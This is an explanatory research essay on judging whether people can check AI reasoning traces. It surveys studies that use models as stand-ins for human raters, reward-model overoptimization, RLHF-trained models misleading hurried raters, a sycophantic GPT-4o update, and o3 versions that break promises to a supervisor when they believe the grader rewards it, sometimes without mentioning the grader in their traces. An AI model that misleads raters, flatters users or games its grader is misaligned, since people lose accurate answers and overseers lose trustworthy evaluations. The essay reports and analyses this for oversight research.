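Language models matched readers' ratings of clarity better than readability formulas did, and researchers use them in place of human raters in three ways. A model can score a trace's legibility against a written rubric. A weaker model can try to solve a problem using a stronger model's reasoning, which tests whether the trace helps a less capable reader. A model can also give the "correct" or "incorrect" verdict that a human rater would give.

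To predict whether people can check a trace, a stand-in model has to fail on the same traces that people do. A model that caught every error would be an excellent checker, but it couldn't replace human raters in this measurement because it would make every trace look equally easy to verify.

### What a stand-in has to match

Researchers have to compare the model's verdicts with people's item by item, because the two can have the same average accuracy and still miss different errors. Suppose people and a model each catch 70 of 100 planted errors, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 42 of the errors on average, and a developer who uses the model to predict which errors people will miss will do no better than by picking at random.

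Two raters who are usually right will also usually agree, as the students and models did in the study by Zhu and colleagues. It is more informative to test whether people and the model make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict from their error rates. The model's agreement with people can be compared with the agreement between two people, since we can hardly expect a model to match people better than they match each other.

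The model's ability also has to match the raters'. A far more capable model may fill in a missing step without detecting the gap, and a far weaker one may fail at a step people find obvious.

The agreement also has to hold for new models, for harder tasks, and for text that a developer has optimised to score well with the stand-in. The prover-verifier experiment by Kirchner and colleagues is somewhat encouraging because training against a small verifier made solutions easier for people to judge too.

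### Scoring legibility with a rubric

Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt that has a model score each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. Their prompt includes these examples, for a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4:

| Trace | Final answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full derivation | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Full derivation in German, for a question in English | 5 | 0 | 4 |
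| Only the square root of 25 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Full derivation, then an invented law that gives 2.92 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The same text as in the row above | 6 | not scored | not scored |

The trace in the fourth row gets full marks even though the model rejects its own correct derivation. Emmons and colleagues deliberately don't score correctness, because they want to detect reasoning that becomes unreadable or disappears from the trace. They also skip traces that end in wrong answers, because a model that fails a hard problem often writes a confused trace. This leaves out every trace that could lead a reader to accept a wrong answer, and the rubric doesn't measure whether a reader would catch an error in the traces that remain.

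To test the scoring, the researchers started with one trace about balancing a chemical reaction, which a person had judged to deserve full marks. They damaged it by hand, for example by deleting steps or replacing explanations with flowery nonsense, and revised the prompt until the scores came out as expected. Because they tuned the prompt on these cases, its success on them is weak evidence. They then damaged many more traces automatically, and the scores fell. Encoding the text or scrambling its language cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and removing steps lowered coverage. They did not compare the scores with judgments from independent readers.

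On hard benchmarks, five reasoning models averaged 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 got 98% for coverage, but when Bhambri and colleagues asked people how much they agreed that R1's reasoning had no major gaps, the average was 3.33 out of 5. The problems and the questions differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they are a reason to test the rubric on people.

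Emmons and colleagues repeated the scoring with Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and got similar results. Still, the legibility score of Qwen3 235B fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, a larger difference than the gap between the highest and lowest of the five models under the original rater. Both raters are also Google models, so they may miss the same problems. Developers can use the rubric to detect traces turning into code or gibberish, but a score near 100% gives little information about how easily people can check them.

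### Weaker models as readers

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito cut off a stronger model's trace partway and have a weaker model finish the problem. They repeat this at points throughout the trace and average the weaker model's accuracy, which they call first-order transfer utility. If the weaker model is right 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of the time after a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the trace, the score is 55%. A second measure is higher for traces that help gradually than for traces where all the help comes at a single point.

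They collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The two main readers were small models with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. Transfer utility covers only problems that the stronger models had all solved. These are seven of the 12 models:

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
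|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models rank lowest. That is true of the two GPT-OSS models but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking or DeepSeek-R1. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, but the overall ranks of the 12 models correlate at only −0.17, which could easily be chance.

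Longer traces tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68. A small model can easily read a long trace, but a person with 45 seconds may not finish it, so human raters could rank these models quite differently. The ranking hardly changed when a different small model read the traces, but this consistency among small models doesn't show that human raters would produce the same ranking.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts verification, using small models as the verifiers. The verifiers judged whether complete traces were correct, and some traces contained planted or natural errors. For mathematics, a larger share of the verifiers' objections were justified when the traces came from models with higher transfer utility (correlations of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones), and the verifiers also caught more errors. For the LSAT puzzles with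 planted errors, their objections were again more often justified (0.82), but they caught no more errors (−0.32). For the science questions, the relationship disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. They suggest that small models lack the facts needed to check such traces.

People might lack the same facts, or might look them up. Every reader was a model, so the study doesn't show which people would do, and Roytburg and colleagues leave the comparison with people to future work.

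### Reaching the same answer

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, also give one model's trace to another. They define "verifiability" as the share of questions on which the receiving model gives the same answer as the sender, right or wrong. Across four senders and seven receivers, verifiability averaged 97% on grade-school arithmetic and 81% on commonsense questions.

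This measures whether the receiver reaches the sender's conclusion, which is close to the opposite of catching errors. If the sender is right on 80% of the questions, a receiver that copies every answer scores 100%, while one that catches and corrects every mistake scores only 80%. Senders also had to state their answers at the end, so a receiver that saw the whole trace could copy the answer without following any of the steps.

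Another of Aggarwal and colleagues' measures, deceptiveness, comes closer to testing verification. They had each sender put a fatal error into its own reasoning, then showed the result to receivers that had already answered the question correctly. The receivers switched to a wrong answer 49% of the time on the arithmetic problems and 28–30% on science and commonsense questions. But the receivers' instructions were to answer "using the logic provided". A person with those instructions might knowingly apply a faulty rule.

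The senders also differed in how well they followed instructions to insert an error. Corrupted traces from Phi4-Reasoning misled receivers in 77% of the arithmetic cases, compared with 15% for a version of DeepSeek-R1, which often declined and returned correct reasoning.

A third measure, correctability, is the share of a receiver's own mistakes that it fixes when given a correct trace. It averaged 64–74%, but some of these fixes may not involve reasoning. One receiver, Gemma3-12B, answered only 50 of 757 four-option science questions correctly on its own, when guessing would give about 189. It probably failed to put its answers in the required format, and may have learned the format from the traces.

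Two people read the corrupted traces, but only to judge whether they were coherent attempts at the question. Where all the annotators agreed, they judged that about a quarter of the traces were not coherent attempts. The study didn't ask people to find the errors, so it can't show whether a model's behaviour predicts how well people find them.

### Which steps mattered to the model?

A step in a reasoning trace can change the answer of the model writing it, as well as a reader's answer. Du and colleagues tested whether model judges can tell from the text which steps affect the model's answer. They reran the model to measure this, and called a step consequential if it shifted the probability of the model's original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test set, fewer than 2% of steps were consequential.

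The judges were poor at identifying consequential steps. The researchers scored them on how reliably the steps they rated highest were consequential, and compared this with a noise ceiling, the score from using half of the reruns to predict the labels from the other half. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of the ceiling. Models trained for the task reached about half of the ceiling on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on traces with right answers. The result on wrong answers may depend on an easy cue, since the consequential step in those traces is often the one that states the final answer.

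These results concern faithfulness more than verification. In the triangle trace, writing 16 cm may not have affected the model's answer. If so, that step's measured importance would be zero, even though it is the step a rater should flag. Du and colleagues also point out that a logically necessary step can have no measured importance if the model reliably reaches the right answer when rerun from just before it. So a judge who fails this test may still be good at finding false steps.

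### Models and people judging the same reasoning

Park and colleagues gave the altered chains of moral reasoning from their human study to six models. Omissions were the hardest errors for the models to detect, as they had been for people. The models caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details. This suggests that people and models find the same types of error difficult. But only one person judged each version of a chain, so the study cannot show whether people and models miss the same individual errors.

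The wording of the prompt mattered too. When the prompt defined the error types, a model's d' for omissions rose from 0.35 to 1.65. People, who got only the general question, scored about 0.75 (all d' values are calculated from the reported rates). A prompt aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the model then flagged half of the sound chains. Rewording the question can make the same model look worse or better than people, so researchers need to settle on a prompt before they compare the two.

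Other 2026 studies compare people and models item by item. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to six Olympiad problems and had two experts grade 48 of the solutions from 0 to 7 (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026). *GTBench* (2026) compares experts with a model judge on proofs in graph theory. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6-sol labelled errors in the traces of AI agents. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants and a model graded the same student proofs.

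| Study | Measure | Between two people | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.76 | Lower for all 20 models |
| *GTBench* | Kappa | 0.52 and 0.57 | 0.48 to 0.64 |
| *AlphaDiana* | Share of labels that match | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* | Share of quality grades that match | 86.7% | 62.7% and 67.3% |

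(Weighted kappa penalises large differences between grades more than small ones.) In two of these studies, a model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. In the other two it did worse, so a model that agrees well with people on one task won't necessarily do so on another, or even throughout the same task. On a late part of the student proofs, which built on earlier parts, the two groups of assistants agreed with each other 93% of the time, but the model agreed with either group only 33% of the time.

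The reasons for disagreement also matter, because researchers can correct for consistent harshness or leniency by moving the pass mark, but not for a model that misses different errors from those people miss. When two teaching assistants disagreed, one of them had often missed an error. When the model disagreed with an assistant, it had often found the same error but penalised it more heavily. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test on university-level proofs, model judges did the opposite, giving generous credit to proofs in which they had identified a fatal flaw.

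Different models also make different mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compares three leading models that score similarly when they check agents' work against a list of requirements. The average overlap between their sets of errors was 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If people's errors closely matched those of one model, they could not closely match those of the other two. Researchers therefore have to validate each model separately, and again when they replace it with a newer version.

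### When the stand-in gives the wrong answer

A poor stand-in can reverse an experiment's conclusion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. A single advocate, who argued for either the right or the wrong answer, did not help them (51% before and 49% after).

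Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% when GPT-5.2 was the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Debate helps people, but a researcher who tested it only on Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it.

The models and people in this comparison were badly matched in ability, because the models started at 85% and had little room to improve. The experiment was balanced so that about half the people already held a mistaken belief about the topic, which probably helps explain why they started below 50%. Carro and colleagues tried to simulate such beliefs in the models, but debate still brought no comparable gain in most settings.

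### Validation that flatters the model

Some ways of checking a stand-in make it look better than it is. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that the best model graders correlated with human grades at least as well as two human graders correlated with each other. But the researchers compared the models with grades that the two people had reconciled after reviewing their disagreements, and such grades contain less random error than one person's. If two graders' scores correlate at 0.6, the scores of a third, equally good grader would correlate at about 0.67 with their average. A model could therefore appear slightly better than a person when it is only as good or a little worse.

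Showing reviewers the model's labels is another problem. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compares automatic detectors of agents' behaviour with a human reviewer who could see the detectors' labels. For 67 of 90 traces, the reviewer confirmed all the labels in one step. One detector looked for agents verifying their own work, which the reviewer found in 6 of 81 traces. Two raters who said "no" that often at random would agree 86% of the time, so a high rate of agreement means little. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29 for this detector.

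Errors by the human rater can instead make a model look worse than it is. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a panel of three models disagreed with a human grader on 121 of 1,000 proofs. A stronger model then graded 40 of the disputed proofs without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the panel on 18. The stronger model may make the same mistakes as the panel, so this doesn't prove that the human grader was wrong, but it is a reason to have several people judge each item.

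When several people judge each item, researchers can express a model's value as the size of the largest human panel whose performance it matches. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) does this for seven models that screen sentence pairs in grammar tests. No model matched a panel of more than one judge, and on one of the two test sets, six of the seven did not match even a single judge. The same measure would work for reasoning traces, with the majority verdict of a separate group of raters as the reference.

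### Using a model to stretch human verdicts

Researchers can have a model judge every trace, have people judge a random sample, and use the sample to correct the model's average. The corrected estimate of people's accuracy is sound even if the model is a poor stand-in, but a poor stand-in saves hardly any human work. With the best weighting and a large number of model verdicts, n human verdicts give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) human verdicts would alone, where r is the correlation between the person being right on an item and the model being right on it.

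If r is 0.5, 1,000 human verdicts are worth about 1,330. The agreement that Zhu and colleagues found when students and models both saw the reasoning implies an r of only about 0.13. At that value, 1,000 verdicts would be worth about 1,016.

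## What happens when a model is trained to win raters' approval?

Researchers usually test a proxy on text that nobody wrote to score well on it. If a developer then rewards a model for high scores, the model starts to write differently, and the earlier test may no longer apply. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Splitting sentences to lower a reading grade is a crude trick, and a model can learn less obvious ones in training without anyone looking for them.

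In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), 49% of a model's solutions are careful, 49% are hasty, and 2% contain invented citations. Careful solutions have a 90% chance of being right, hasty ones 60%, and those with invented citations 40%. A rater who is impressed by citations scores each solution at 0.6 times its chance of being right, plus 0.4 if it cites anything. Careful solutions therefore score 0.54, hasty ones 0.36, and those with invented citations 0.64. Across the model's ordinary output, the score has a correlation of 0.82 with the chance of being right, so it looks like a good proxy.

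Now a developer has the model write several solutions and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling.

| Solutions written | Average score of the one kept | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.63 | 47% |

A set of four solutions usually includes a careful one and none with invented citations. A set of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one with invented citations, which then gets the highest score. The average score rises as the number of solutions grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

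A flawed measure doesn't always lead to this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The harm comes when a measure overrates something the model can produce more of.

### Reward models

A standard way to train a model on people's approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to improve summaries of Reddit posts. People first compared pairs of summaries and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score, r, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B:

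P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If one summary scores a point higher than another, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a person would prefer it. In the last step, the original model writes many summaries, and training makes it more likely to write ones that score highly. The reward model does the scoring because it can score far more summaries than people can. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score when the writing drifted from the original model's, since the reward model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

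People liked the summaries more after light training against the reward model, but less after heavier training. Eventually, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

A proxy can also stop working even if no model is trained on it. ROUGE, a metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, matched people's choices about 57% of the time on summaries from models without RLHF. On summaries from the RLHF model, it matched them about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

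Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall more precisely. Human comparisons were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed this curve:

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Reward models trained on more comparisons did better. But estimating α and β requires gold scores, so a developer who has only the proxy can't use the formula to locate the peak.

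The gold standard was also a model, so the curve shows how one model's scores diverge from another's. It doesn't cover the case that matters most for verification, in which people share the reward model's weaknesses. When a trick earns an output an undeserved high score from the reward model, a person who reads the output can reject it, unless the trick fools them too.

### An experiment with real raters

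*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win raters' approval teaches it to mislead them. The models in the study are small and now old, but researchers still cite the result.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgments of such arguments. The other used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. In the programming task, a model wrote code for difficult problems. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest of the available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study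 had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, and the students had ten minutes and could run the code. The raters judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF.

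| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |

After training, the models got barely more questions right, but raters approved of their answers more. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain why it rose.

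The raters became more willing to approve outputs, and they also became worse at telling right from wrong. If the share of correct outputs stayed constant, the changes in approval and error imply that approved wrong outputs rose by about 8, 11 and 14 points as a share of all outputs, while approved correct outputs changed by about +1, −5 and 0 points. Greater willingness to approve alone would have raised both.

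However, raters' accuracy on the reading task was close to chance from the start. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), which would take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words per minute. In three minutes, a rater could read only about a fifth of a passage, so raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument and its quotations, some of which the model had invented.

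In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

Wen and colleagues called the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". Other researchers had made models deceptive through special prompts, training data or rewards, but Wen and colleagues claimed that standard RLHF had this effect without anyone intending it. As support, they reported that models trained directly on correctness misled raters far less.

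### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) disputed that claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* When they reran the experiment's code, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

This happened because, according to the code, the reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument during training, but never the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model writing the arguments saw only the opening of each story. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether these shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it judged that about 86–88% did not. GPT-4o may have misjudged some cases, but it answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full stories. So for most questions, the model writing the arguments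 could only guess the answer and make its guess sound convincing.

The researchers then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original experiment showed no real improvement. The model started at about the level of guessing between two options, even though it had the full story. Chandna and colleagues attribute this low start to limited preliminary training, so some of the gain may reflect the model learning to use an ability it already had.

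A further run by Chandna and colleagues complicates their explanation. They kept the newer model and the other changes but took the full stories away again. As they expected, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But the run did not show reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Missing information therefore prevented the model from learning to be right, but it did not reproduce the original pattern by itself. The arguments may still have been harmful, because a model can become more persuasive while its accuracy stays flat. Testing for this would have required human raters, and they did not repeat the human study in any setting.

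The original authors replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people who evaluate models also work with limited information. The first author added that judges in earlier research had not had all the information either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help deciding whether an argument was correct.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with the human part of the experiment, where raters could consult the story. The reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. The paper did not make this clear. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the other model's inputs, even though that model received part of the story.

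### What the dispute leaves standing

The criticism affects the paper's two claims differently. The first claim is that these outputs fooled people. The flaws in training explain why the model produced them, but they don't change the raters' verdicts. After the model was trained, raters accepted more wrong answers to the same questions, and most individual raters made more errors (71% and 76% of them in the two reading conditions, and 90% in programming). This result holds for small models and raters in a hurry.

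The second claim is that standard training causes the effect. The reading task now gives this claim very little support, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the story from both models.

The programming task is less clear. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These limits probably aren't the whole explanation. If the models trained on correctness had the same limits, something else must explain why they misled raters less, and the obvious candidate is the reward. But the reward was for passing two easy tests and didn't come from a reward model trained on human judgments, so this was not standard RLHF either.

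The programming result shows only that training a model on a reward that imitates the raters' own shortcut can produce wrong programs that get past them. Nobody had asked this model to deceive, unlike OpenAI's sneaky prover. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that raters caught fewer wrong answers after more ordinary preference training, although those raters were models.

In November 2026, *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* still made the stronger claim, citing the experiment as evidence that models trained with human feedback learn to mislead evaluators "without being trained to".

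### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that incentive in *RLHS*, using a shopping chatbot that had access to every product's features when the customer did not. They trained one version on how satisfied customers were right after the conversation, and another on how satisfied they were after learning more about how the purchase turned out. In both cases, a language model played the customer during training.

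They then tested the chatbots on 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate satisfaction | Trained on later satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the decision (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price. People's first ratings did not distinguish between the two chatbots. For the chatbot trained on immediate satisfaction, those ratings were also not significantly correlated with the value of the decision.

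The human test included no untrained chatbot, so it shows that the two kinds of feedback lead to different behaviour, but not how far training changed either chatbot. In simulations, customers' satisfaction rose during training on immediate feedback while the value of their decisions fell. The simulated customers may have been easier to please than real ones, but real customers were misled too.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

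OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

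According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before OpenAI released the model, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It went with the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

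The trial with users was a weak safeguard because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had used as a reward. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure. The testers were at least judging something other than users' approval.

This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it gives no figures. The update combined several changes, so the account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings. It concerns how users felt about conversations, and nobody asked them to check reasoning. Still, it is a real case in which a developer optimised for approval, measured approval, and released a model that it had to withdraw within days.

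### Siding with the grader

In all these cases, training changes what a model writes. A model might also learn to predict what its grader will reward and aim for that. This is hard to distinguish from doing the task well, because both lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards good work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse.

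Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. Other results make it less likely that the later version simply absorbed the documents better. When the researchers used documents about coding style, the models' tendency to follow the grader grew over training, while the way they resolved conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

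The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the beliefs were artificial. The grader was an automated scorer, so the study doesn't show that a model would treat a human rater the same way. If a model did, raters' verdicts on problems they can check would be weak evidence of how it behaves on problems they can't.

Reading the reasoning trace only sometimes reveals that a model is acting to please its grader. In tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to please it in 39–42%. The trace never mentioned the grader in at least some of the cases where the models acted to please it.
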